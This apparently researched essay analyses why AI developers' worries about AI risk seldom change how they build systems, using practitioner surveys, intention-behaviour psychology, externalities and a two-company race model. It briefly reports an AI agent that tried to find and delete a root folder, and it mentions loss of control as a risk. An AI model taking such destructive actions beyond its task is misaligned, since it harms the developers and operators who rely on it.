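# Why practitioners' concern about AI risk rarely changes how they build AI

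## What counts as concern and what counts as a change in engineering

Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems say the technology carries serious risks, from faulty software to machines that escape human control. The term "practitioners" covers anyone whose work shapes an AI system, including researchers who train large models, engineers who build shopping assistants on top of them, and programmers who let AI tools edit a company's code. People often claim that practitioners' concern rarely changes how they design, train, test and release systems. This claim can be tested. Some practitioners aren't concerned, some worry about something other than what the person asking has in mind, and some do act on their concern.

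Some programmers who worry about the risks of AI coding agents still approve the agents' actions without close review. These agents are programs, built on large language models, that write code and take actions such as running commands or reading files, often after asking permission. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use them. For each of five risks, including unsafe commands and leaks of secrets such as passwords, between 62% and 68% were very or extremely concerned. Yet 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. These groups must overlap, so at least about 30% of respondents were highly concerned about leaked secrets and also often approved some actions without close review.

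Respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were no more careful than the rest. Of those who had, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not, and the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Greater concern was associated with some privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details before writing a prompt, but not with the use of safeguards (measures that lower the chance or the harm of a failure) in any of the 80 pairings that Wu and colleagues tested. Both concern and behavior were self-reported, and the respondents were a convenience sample from social media and a paid survey panel. Approving without close review is sometimes reasonable, since many commands are harmless. It is harder to justify when an agent asks to read secrets or other sensitive files, yet 21%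 said they often did so in that situation.

### Who can change what

Researchers who train models and programmers who use them can change very different things, so the same inaction means something different in each role. Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose models. Downstream developers build products on models that someone else trained. Programmers who use AI coding tools may not make AI products at all, but they decide what the tools may do to their software.

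| Choice | Staff of frontier AI companies | Downstream developers | Programmers who use AI coding tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Select and filter what the model learns from | Choose what the product can look up, and any data for extra training | Choose which files and details the tool sees |
| Training | Set the methods and the intended behaviour | Can adjust some models, cannot redo the original training | No say |
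| Tests | Test for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Test the product in its own setting | Test and review the code that the tool writes |
| Release | Decide whether and in what form a model goes out | Decide when the product launches | Decide which changes to accept, within team rules |
| Permissions | Set limits and defaults in the company's own products | Set the product's tools, access and approval points | Approve actions and change settings, within limits from employer and vendor |

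At a frontier company, these powers belong more to the company than to any one employee. A researcher may design the test that exposes a dangerous ability and have no vote on whether the result delays the release. Some of the choices are also hard to undo. If the company publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), anyone can download them and remove many of the safeguards. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest protection for outsiders to remove, but a developer who comes to the model after training cannot add it.

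Downstream developers control more than they sometimes suggest, since they decide which databases an agent can reach and when a human must sign off. But they inherit the model's reliability. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents, who typically wrote an agent's rules into its prompt. One pointed out that the agent can break these rules, so they do not really constrain it. A developer in that position can take a tool away from the agent but cannot retrain the model to follow the rules.

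For programmers, much depends on the tool default, meaning what the product does when the user chooses nothing. Anthropic decided that from August 14, 2026, new sessions of its coding agent on individual and team plans would start in a mode where an automatic check replaces most permission requests (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users can switch back, and an administrator can fix a default for a whole organisation or turn the mode off, but neither can decide what the vendor offers to everyone else. The groups also overlap. Anthropic uses the same default for its own staff, so a person who helps train frontier models may also be a programmer who has to choose a permission setting.

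### Concern about what?

"AI risk" covers at least four kinds of harm. The first is harm from faulty products. One IBM developer's agent, for example, drew the security team's attention when it tried to find and delete a root folder, the top of a computer's file system. The second is misuse, in which someone deliberately does harm with a product that works as intended, such as by making fake sexual images of a classmate or automating a cyberattack. The third is harm to society, such as job losses, which can happen without a fault or a bad actor. The fourth is loss of control, in which advanced AI systems could come to operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it.

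Someone who worries about one of these risks may not worry about another. The IBM developers Lee and colleagues interviewed prioritized risks to the product and the business over job displacement and users' privacy. Model developers often overlook malicious use, misinformation and social engineering (tricking people rather than machines), according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025). The five worries in the coding-agent survey are nearly all about leaks and unsafe software, so the survey provides little evidence of whether respondents fear loss of control or would act on that fear.

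A fair measure of the gap between concern and practice compares worry about a particular risk with a choice that bears on that risk and that the person has the power to make. A researcher who fears loss of control and skips a privacy review has not acted against a stated concern, because the two have little to do with each other. Some safeguards complicate the comparison because they address several risks at once. Tight limits on an agent's permissions reduce the damage from a mistake or from an outside attacker who hijacks the agent, and they would also matter if the agent pursued goals of its own. A team may adopt them because a client asked, without considering the largest risks.

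### Four explanations for a gap

If a practitioner says AI is dangerous but ships the same product, on the same day, as an unworried colleague, the concern may be weak or about something else. A questionnaire that lists five risks and asks how worrying each one is will record some worries that respondents never think about at work. Some practitioners also have little concern to act on. *We are not Future-ready* (2025), a study of AI developers in Europe, cites an earlier survey that found low awareness of security and privacy risks among machine learning practitioners. If weak concern were the full explanation, people with strong and specific worries should still behave differently from everyone else. The coding-agent survey offers only patchy support for that, in privacy habits but not in safeguards.

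A second explanation is that people are concerned but cannot act because they lack authority, time, knowledge or a method that works. The developers in the study by Lee and colleagues lacked mature controls for agents, and often could reduce a risk only by removing the autonomy that made the agent useful. Limited attention can also keep people from acting on their concern. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. They caught it 13.6% of the time. Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more requests blocked it about 5% of the time. The testers may have been careless because their own code was not at stake, and those who got through 50 requests may have been inclined to click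 quickly from the start. Still, fatigue would produce this decline, and it is not obvious that indifference alone would.

In other cases, the person could act but has incentives to prioritize other things. The IBM developers hesitated over safeguards that took time, made the product less valuable or seemed like another team's job. Deadlines, targets and competitors all discourage such safeguards, an effect known as production pressure. It is easy to confuse with inability to act, because "we had no time" can describe either.

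One attempt to tell these two explanations apart comes from a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, where more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials updated a shared list of priorities for AI safety research. Their consensus document distinguishes the state of the art, roughly what known methods can achieve, from the state of practice, what developers do with them. The group judged that developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with established techniques such as better instructions to the model, further training, monitoring, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Researchers had predicted some of the prominent incidents and known the remedies for years, but market incentives alone had not been enough to get the remedies used. For AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, the group considers the science comparatively mature and sees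 the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, adoption, and safeguards that people cannot easily remove.

That is expert judgement, and the group gives no count of preventable incidents, but the judgement carries some weight because staff of frontier AI companies were among the contributors. Incentives may explain inaction on some risks, and inability may explain it on others. The same group points to a 2025 competition in which participants found over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems, and it considers methods for managing many interacting agents immature. The group says research is still needed on why organisations leave out safeguards they know about.

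Practitioners may also act on their concern in ways that an observer does not see. A programmer who runs an agent in a sealed environment with no real data can approve every request fairly safely, but someone who saw only the approval log would think this reckless. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of respondents said that they restrict what their agents can reach. The same researchers cite usage records in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Such unseen precautions could account for a good part of the apparent gap between concern and practice. However, the survey offers partial evidence against this explanation. Developers who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use safeguards, in any of 110 pairings, and they tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. Hidden action is harder to rule out at a frontier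 company, since outsiders seldom hear of an experiment that a team decided not to run.

### Evidence that engineering changed

Engineering behaviour means what people do in design, data work, training, testing, release and maintenance, rather than what they say about it. The best evidence of a change is a trace left by the work, such as code that adds a safeguard, a permission setting, a record of tests and of what the team did after a bad result, a delayed release, or a dropped feature. Experiments are slightly weaker evidence because they record real actions in an artificial setting. Self-report, in a survey or an interview, is weaker than both, although interviews are often the only way to learn someone's reasons. A public statement, such as the one from AI company staff in July 2026, is evidence of concern but not, by itself, of a change in engineering.

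Self-report ranks low as evidence even when everyone is honest, because people misjudge their own work. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools made them faster, though they took 19% longer, and another in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it secure. Their own survey has a similar weakness. In it, 63% of respondents said they require approval or a warning before risky actions. Anthropic's records show that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. The two populations differ, though 79% of the survey's respondents listed Claude Code among the agents they use most. The same person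 could also fit both figures by requiring approval on one project and switching it off on the next. That difference can be seen in a settings file but not in a survey answer about what someone generally does.

Traces also need interpretation. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are inattentive, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they can evidently say no. Anthropic published these numbers to justify a change to its product, and its interpretation, that people click by reflex, is the one that favours the change. The dangerous-command experiment supports that interpretation better than the approval rate does.

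It also matters who made the change. When a vendor alters a default, millions of logged decisions can shift in a week without any programmer becoming more or less concerned. That is a real change in engineering, but the vendor made it. Release delays and dropped features are also ambiguous, because products slip for many mundane reasons and teams drop features that nobody wanted. A convincing case needs evidence linking the worry to the decision, such as a dated test result followed by a revised release plan, or a comparison with a similar team that did not share the worry. Because "rarely" describes a rate, individual cases are not enough to support it or refute it. A company may announce that it held back a model on safety grounds, which counts as one case of action. To know how common such cases are, one also needs to count the releases that went ahead on schedule while someone on the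 team was worried, and companies seldom report those cases.

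## Theories of why concern does not lead to action

Psychologists have long studied the gap between what people intend and what they do, but mostly in exercise, diet, medical screening and other health habits, where people decide for themselves and bear most of the consequences. AI engineers work for companies that compete with each other, so a full explanation also needs economics. It needs philosophy too, because many people who worry about AI but keep building it think they have a good reason to.

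### From concern to intention

According to the psychologist Icek Ajzen's *Theory of planned behavior* (1991), people act when they intend to and have enough control to do so. An intention here is a readiness to put effort into a particular act. It depends on the person's attitude to the act (whether doing it seems good or bad), the subjective norm (the pressure they feel from other people), and perceived behavioural control (how easy or difficult they expect the act to be). Actual control also matters, since a determined person may still lack the time, money, skills or cooperation the act requires.

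Suppose an engineer is deciding, three days before a launch, whether to test if the new model helps people write malicious software. The engineer may think the test is worthwhile but expect colleagues to resent the delay, and may not know how to build it. General worry about AI can make the test seem more worthwhile, but it doesn't make colleagues more willing to wait or teach the engineer how to build the test. Newcastle University's *Theory of Planned Behaviour* notes that perceived control covers only whether a person can perform an act, not whether the act will achieve anything. An engineer who could easily run the test but expects managers to ignore the result therefore has high perceived control but sees little point in testing.

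Ajzen and his colleague Martin Fishbein also proposed the correspondence principle, which holds that a measure predicts an act well only if it refers to that same act in the same setting. To predict whether people will give money to the Red Cross, researchers should ask whether they intend to do that, rather than whether they intend to give money in general or to help the Red Cross. The belief that AI could cause a catastrophe is much further from any engineering act than those intentions are from a Red Cross donation. To predict whether an engineer will run the malicious-software test before Friday's launch, researchers should ask whether the engineer intends to run it before then, even if the launch slips. General concern may better predict the overall pattern of someone's choices over a year, because the peculiarities of single acts average out.

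### How often people do what they intend

*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports that Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier meta-analyses in 2002, covering 422 studies, and found a correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour. Intentions therefore accounted for about 28% of the differences in behaviour (0.53 squared). *Implementation Intentions* cites a separate result of Sheeran's, that people acted on their good intentions 53% of the time, which matches the correlation only by coincidence. Most of the mismatch between intentions and behaviour came from people who meant to act and didn't, rather than from people who acted without meaning to.

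A newer synthesis, Conner and Norman's *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (2025), reports somewhat lower average correlations with behaviour, at 0.42 for intentions across 465 studies and 0.30 for attitudes across 426. Part of this reflects habit, since someone who already runs every morning will both intend to run and go running. Adjusting for past behaviour lowers the correlations to 0.22 for intentions and 0.14 for attitudes. The adjusted figures are a better guide to whether worried engineers will *change* how they work. They may still overstate the link, because worry about a risk differs from a favourable attitude to a particular precaution, and Sheeran and Webb note that perceptions of risk predict behaviour less well than intentions do. Wu and colleagues asked coding-agent users about their worries rather than their intentions to use particular safeguards, so a weak association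 was likely even if every respondent was sincere.

Correlations also can't show that stronger intentions cause people to act. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran gathered 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to either a programme that strengthened their intentions or a control group, then compared their behaviour. The programmes raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 puts about 64% of the treated group above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the programme had no effect. A talk that makes engineers more determined to test for misuse should therefore lead to some extra testing, though less than their answers to a questionnaire after the talk would suggest. Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments in which the programme barely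 changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20, so programmes can also change what people do in other ways, such as by making them more confident.

Some intentions predict behaviour better than others. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 for people whose intentions wavered. In research on physical activity, conflict with another goal weakened the link in six of nine tests. An engineer who intends both to test thoroughly and to launch on Friday faces a similar conflict. Programmes that improved attitudes had smaller effects on precautions that people must take often, such as eating well, than on occasional ones, such as cancer screening. If the same pattern holds in software, greater concern should have more effect on how practitioners handle a single pre-release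 test than on how they handle frequent permission requests.

Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which people were less likely to carry out an intention that helped define who they were if others noticed it, apparently because the recognition already felt like success. Researchers who speak publicly about AI risk might likewise do less about it once they are known for caring about safety. This is only one line of laboratory work, though, and a public statement could equally commit someone to act by making it embarrassing not to.

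For people who intend to act and keep failing to, the best-tested remedy is an if-then plan, which sets in advance when they will act and what they will do. An engineer might decide, "If the model scores above the agreed limit on the malicious-software test, then I will write to the release manager before doing anything else." Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*, found an average improvement of 0.65 standard deviations across 94 tests. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, extended the analysis to 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when people put them in the if-then form, rehearsed them and strongly wanted the goal, so they suit people who already want to act. Tracking progress also helps. Across 138 programmes that greatly increased self-monitoring,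 behaviour improved by 0.40 standard deviations, and by more when people wrote their progress down or showed it to others.

### Awareness, motivation and ability

Ordinary computer users also often ignore security advice. As of early 2018, fewer than 10% of Google account holders had turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password. *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)* (Das, Faklaris and colleagues, 2022) reviewed why, and concluded that security differs from most things people want from a computer. Its benefit is that something bad doesn't happen, it is always secondary to the task at hand, and few people can picture how a software update protects them. Many AI safeguards have the same drawbacks. For example, a filter that stops one harmful answer in a million appears to do nothing on almost any given day.

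Das and colleagues argue that a person must overcome three barriers to take a precaution. The first is awareness of both the threat and the remedy. People gain this awareness from conversations, news stories and warnings, though repeated warnings lose their effect.

People who are aware of a risk may still lack the motivation to act, because they decide the precaution isn't worth it. This can be rational. The security researcher Cormac Herley argued that the effort of following all security advice for a lifetime might outweigh the losses it prevents. Other people's behaviour can also encourage or discourage precautions. In an experiment with 50,000 Facebook users, showing people how many of their friends used optional security tools made them more likely to explore those tools. But a separate analysis found that people with only a few friends who used the tools were less likely to adopt them,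 perhaps because the early adopters seemed paranoid. The first engineer on a team to insist on tests for loss of control may similarly discourage colleagues from adopting them.

The last barrier is ability. A willing person has to know how to apply the precaution and how to tell whether it worked. The second is especially hard in security, where people may be able to show that no one has broken into a system yet but can't prove that it is safe.

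Das and colleagues treat all three as necessary, so they favour remedies that address all of them at once. They present the framework as a way to organise thinking and say that nobody has validated it empirically as a model. They built it for users rather than developers, but *I Don’t Know If We’re Doing Good* (Lee, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to AI practitioners' privacy work, and Lee and colleagues used it again in the IBM interviews. The adaptation also needs to include authority, because an engineer, unlike a phone owner, may pass all three barriers and still need someone else's permission.

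An example with invented numbers shows how these requirements together can stop most worried engineers from acting. Of 100 engineers who are seriously worried about AI, 60 can see how the risk arises in the component they work on. Half of those 60 know a method that would reduce it, and half of those 30 have time to use it before the deadline. Of the remaining 15, 40% have the authority to make the change, so six engineers act. An observer who compared the surveys with the code would conclude that 94% of worried engineers ignore their worries, although in this example all 100 would have acted if they could.

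Raising concern further would not change how many people act here, since all 100 are already worried. If everyone could see the risk in their own component, the number who act would rise from six to ten. Giving everyone a method would raise it to 12, as would giving everyone time, and giving everyone authority would raise it to 15. Giving everyone both time and authority would raise it to 30, which is more than the two separate gains combined, because some people lack both and would still be stopped if they got only one.

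Real barriers overlap more than this. Senior engineers, for example, tend to have authority and so can make time. If 60, 50, 50 and 40 of the original 100 engineers passed the four steps, and the 40 who passed the fourth also passed the other three, 40 would be able to act instead of six. How the engineers who can act are spread across teams also matters, because one engineer can sometimes fix a problem for a whole team. If six in every 100 can act, a randomly chosen team of ten has about a 46% chance of including at least one of them.

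### Costs that fall on other people

Economic explanations apply even to people who, unlike the engineers in that example, are able to reduce the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $2 million and would prevent $10 million of expected harm, of which $1 million would fall on the company through lawsuits and lost customers. Adding the safeguard is worthwhile for society but leaves the company $1 million worse off. Economists call the other $9 million an externality, a cost that the people who cause it do not bear. The managers may be quite worried about that $9 million, but their worry doesn't change the decision unless they are willing to give up profit. A court or regulator could change it by making the company bear at least $2 million of the harm.

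Working in a team can also make people less inclined to act on a problem, because others could act instead. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Practitioners in *Privy* (2025), a study of a tool for finding privacy risks in AI product ideas, felt little obligation to deal with privacy unless privacy experts raised it.

A simple game shows why people who are concerned can still fail to act. Several engineers notice the same flaw. Anyone who reports it loses 1 point (perhaps through an unpleasant meeting), and every engineer gains 5 points if at least one person reports it. An engineer who was alone would report it, since 5 is more than 1. In a group, each would rather somebody else did. If they all reason alike, each stays silent with a probability *q* that makes reporting and staying silent equally attractive. For this to hold, the chance that all the others stay silent,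 which is *q* raised to the power of the number of other engineers, must equal 1/5. With two engineers, *q* is 0.2, and the chance that nobody reports the flaw is 4%. With ten, *q* is about 0.84, and that chance rises to about 17%. If the team names one person to report flaws, that person faces the same choice as an engineer who is alone.

### "Someone else will build it"

A worried researcher may also say that refusing to work on AI would change nothing, because the company would hire someone equally skilled. The philosopher Jonathan Glover criticised this replaceability argument in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons while agreeing that it would be better if the country did no such research. Glover points out that if "someone else will" were a good enough defence, it would also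 excuse a hired killer.

Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that Glover's essay defends the view that only consequences matter, so an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But Glover objects that "someone else will do it" rarely shows that the total consequences are the same. A scientist who cares about social benefit and turns down a research job can look for more useful work, which the rival applicant probably wouldn't have done. Taking the job makes the research a little more respectable among colleagues, while refusing it on principle makes it a little less so. The scientist who refuses can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects can also grow through what Glover calls spirals, as in a run on a currency, where each person who sells gives the next a reason to sell.

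Glover admits that these side effects are not always decisive. A scientist with no influence, a large family to support and little hope of other work might make things no better by refusing. The same is presumably true of some AI engineers. Others have rare skills, and if one of them leaves, the company may need months to find a replacement, who may be less able, which would slow the work, or less careful, which would make it more dangerous. Replaceability therefore has to be judged case by case.

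People often shift from saying "my work makes no difference" to "my work makes only a tiny difference", and Glover answers the second claim separately. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week they have scruples, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but all the villagers go hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a nonzero share of the total harm. Parfit (1981) argued that a small probability of affecting a large number of people also counts, because the large number roughly cancels out the small chance. A programmer whose work raises the probability of a disaster by one in a million can't dismiss that increase as too small to matter if the disaster could kill millions.

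### A race between two companies

Companies make the replaceability argument too, when they say that a less careful rival will build the technology if they don't. Game theory shows how two worried companies can then both do what neither wants. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down for extra safety work or proceed at full speed. All the numbers here are invented. Companies that move at the same speed earn 6 each. If only one proceeds, it earns 10 and the other earns 1. Each company that proceeds also adds an expected accident loss of 2 to *both* companies, since a disaster would bring public anger and strict regulation on the whole industry. Subtracting those losses gives these payoffs:

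| | B slows | B proceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A slows** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −1, B gets 8 |
| **A proceeds** | A gets 8, B gets −1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A gets 8 by proceeding and 6 by slowing. If B proceeds, A gets 2 by proceeding and −1 by slowing. In this prisoner's dilemma, A proceeds whatever it expects B to do, and B does the same, so each gets 2, though both would have got 6 by slowing. The managers need not be hypocrites, because the payoffs in the table already account for their fear of an accident.

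If the companies become more afraid, so that the accident loss they expect from each company that proceeds rises from 2 to 3.5, each still does better by proceeding. Proceeding brings 6.5 rather than 6 if the rival slows, and −1 rather than −2.5 if the rival proceeds. Concern has risen by three-quarters without changing either company's choice. Once the loss is above 4, a company does better to slow if it expects its rival to slow, but it still proceeds if it expects its rival to proceed. Above 5, each company slows whatever the other does. If real races resemble this one, rising concern could leave behaviour unchanged for years and then change it abruptly.

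A fine on any company that proceeds works in much the same way. With the accident loss back at 2, a fine below 2 has no effect. Between 2 and 3, each company will slow if it trusts the other to slow too, and above 3 it will slow whatever the other does.

Better information can change the result even without a fine. Suppose each company pledges to slow down if the other does, and inspectors can quickly detect cheating. Neither can then get ahead in secret, so they are choosing between both slowing, for 6 each, and both proceeding, for 2 each. Without inspection, either could sign the pledge and proceed anyway, which restores the original table. Repeating the game can also help if each company sees what the other did last time and would never cooperate again after being cheated. A company that cheats gains 2 in that round and loses 4 in every later one, so cooperation can last as long as each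 round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. Repetition helps little if both companies believe that whoever wins this round will dominate for good.

The table leaves out other countries and rivals, and the harm to everyone outside the two companies. It also assumes that A and B agree about the danger, but each may believe that its own systems are safer, which can make proceeding look like the responsible choice.

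### Building AI in order to make it safer

Someone can be concerned about AI risk and keep building AI without being inconsistent. Suppose a researcher thinks a company's project has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if someone else takes the job. The researcher expects to reduce that chance by 0.3 percentage points through safety work, and to increase it by 0.1 points by helping the company move faster. Taking the job then lowers the risk by 0.2 points. If the disaster would kill a million people, this saves 2,000 lives on average, so serious concern gives this researcher a reason to join. Working at a frontier AI company is therefore poor evidence that someone's stated concern about risk is insincere.

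The calculation depends on guesses that nobody can check, and the researcher making them has a salary at stake. If the researcher speeds the company up more than expected, and adds 0.4 points of risk instead of 0.1, taking the job makes things worse. To apply replaceability consistently, a researcher who says that someone else would have done the dangerous work also has to consider that someone else might have done the safety work.

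Glover considers a scientist who takes a weapons job to slow the work down, doing just enough to avoid being fired. The scientist would probably develop a habit of deceit that spreads to the rest of their life. Openly arguing for safeguards avoids that problem, but it works only if the employer listens. A person who stays to reduce the risk should do something that an unworried replacement would not, such as spending time on safeguards, objecting to a release, or deciding in advance what would make them quit. If they do the same work as the replacement would, staying doesn't reduce the risk, even if they sincerely intend it to.

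### How to tell the theories apart

The theories recommend different remedies, and evidence could count against each of them.

| Explanation | What should change practice | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak or unspecific intention | Persuading people of the value of one particular safety task, with their colleagues' support | People who firmly intend to do the task, and can, do it no more often than others |
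| Failure to follow through | If-then plans and written records of progress | Plans make no difference to people who already want to act |
| Awareness, motivation and ability | Removing every barrier that the same person faces | A warning alone works as well as a warning plus a usable tool and a reason to use it |
| Costs that fall on outsiders | Liability, regulation or demands from clients | Companies adopt costly safeguards just as readily when only outsiders benefit |
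| Diffusion of responsibility | Giving one named person each risk | Risks that belong to nobody get as much attention |
| A race | Large enough penalties, or limits that rivals can verify | Companies slow down alone, at real cost, while expecting rivals to proceed |
| Staying to make AI safer | More time and influence for worried staff | Worried staff use that time and influence just as unworried staff do |

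Some remedies would work under several of these explanations, so their success would be weak evidence for any one of them. A safer tool default, for example, would help whether engineers overlook the risk, forget their plans or lack time. Giving engineers only information would be a better test. If a clear warning about one specific risk is enough to change what they do, most of them must already have had the motive, means and authority to act. If it changes only their answers to a questionnaire, ignorance was not the main obstacle. A second experiment could then give some of the same engineers protected time and others the authority to delay a release.

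## What surveys of AI practitioners show

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease about the pace has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. It had already spread well beyond them by October 2023, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 35% of them preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked 4,260 researchers whether developers should build AI as quickly as possible. About four in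 ten said no and 29% said yes, according to Tech Brew (2025).

The surveys asked about different things, so the increase from 35% to more than half in three years can't show whether opinion changed. AI Impacts asked which rate of global progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. UCL's respondents could reject "as quickly as possible" and still be content with the current pace. Only a few companies do frontier development, and most AI researchers work elsewhere, so a slowdown in frontier development would probably affect them less than a slowdown in their own field.

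Still, researchers have had reasons to change their minds. Tech Brew points out that the UCL survey came before reasoning models, which work through problems step by step before answering. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Two months later, Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that an Anthropic researcher's resignation post, which accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, had drawn over 110 million views. Anyone surveyed after that had probably heard more about extinction, and from more people, than the 2023 respondents had.

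Researchers may also want AI development to slow down without being willing to slow their own work. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the fear of losing to a rival. A researcher could sincerely answer "much slower" under that assumption and still work at full speed, just as both companies in the two-company race described earlier would prefer that everyone slow down but proceed anyway.

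### How 38% and 3% can both be right

People on opposite sides of the debate about extinction cite these two surveys against each other. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the UCL survey, about 3% named existential risk as their main worry. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy.

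| Survey | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of machines that outperform humans at every task | 38% gave at least 10% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 47% gave at least 10% |
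| AI Impacts, October 2023 | The same, within the next 100 years | 41% gave at least 10% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause such an outcome? | 51% gave at least 10% |
| UCL, June–July 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% of 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk |

AI Impacts asks closed questions, which name an outcome and require a probability. Someone who has never thought about extinction still has to give a number, and zero is a strong claim. UCL asks an open question that names no risk, so people answer with what comes to mind first, and they can give only one main worry. A person can believe there is a 10% chance of extinction decades from now and be more worried about fake videos in next year's election. If about one in eleven of those who gave extinction at least a 10% chance also named it as their top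 worry, a single group of researchers would produce both the 38% and the 3.4%.

The 3% figure for existential risk is also small because of how UCL's team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories, none of which drew more than 10.6% of answers. By the same measure, only 7.1% of researchers worry about jobs and 4.5% about bias, yet few people would conclude that AI researchers don't care about bias. Several categories are close to existential risk, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these total 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer could count in up to three categories. At that limit, the group would be roughly level with malicious use, the most common worry in the table. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the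 existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story, partly because a larger group worried about alignment or control.

The AI Impacts figures have drawn at least as much criticism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that merely asking researchers for a probability of extinction pushes them towards taking it seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues add that such questions treat researchers as forecasters, hide their uncertainty, and come from an organisation focused on existential risk. The survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also support work on reducing that risk.

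Grace and colleagues gave different wordings of some questions to randomly chosen groups, so their data show how much the wording matters. In one group, 51% gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction caused by an inability to control AI. In another, 47% gave at least that chance to extinction from AI in general. The difference is small enough that it could be luck, but the first figure should have been lower, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction. Wording also affected forecasts of when machines will outperform humans at every task. When people were asked for the year by which this would have a 50% chance of happening, their answers put it 17 years away. When others were asked for the chance of it happening by a fixed year, the answers put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which the public's estimates of AI's existential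 risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events.

The 38% and 51% figures are imprecise measures of belief, but it's hard to explain the whole result by wording. The 38% comes from a question that listed good, neutral and bad outcomes together, with extinction as an example of the worst. More than half of respondents gave that worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

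In both surveys, many researchers take catastrophe seriously without ranking it as their top concern. AI Impacts asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion (79%). A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly came seventh, below biased systems that worsen injustice. When UCL's respondents chose from a list of harms, they most often picked disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

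Answers to UCL's open question are probably closer to what researchers think about on a working day, so they are probably a better guide to behaviour than a probability researchers had to make up on the spot. But the correspondence principle implies that neither kind of answer should predict a particular engineering action very well.

Worry about extinction hasn't risen steadily either. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2%. The median in the AI Impacts surveys was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT launched between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, respondents' forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

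### Who answered, and who didn't

AI Impacts got answers from 15% of the researchers it contacted. UCL reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses it analysed come from about 4.3% of the 99,516 people it invited.

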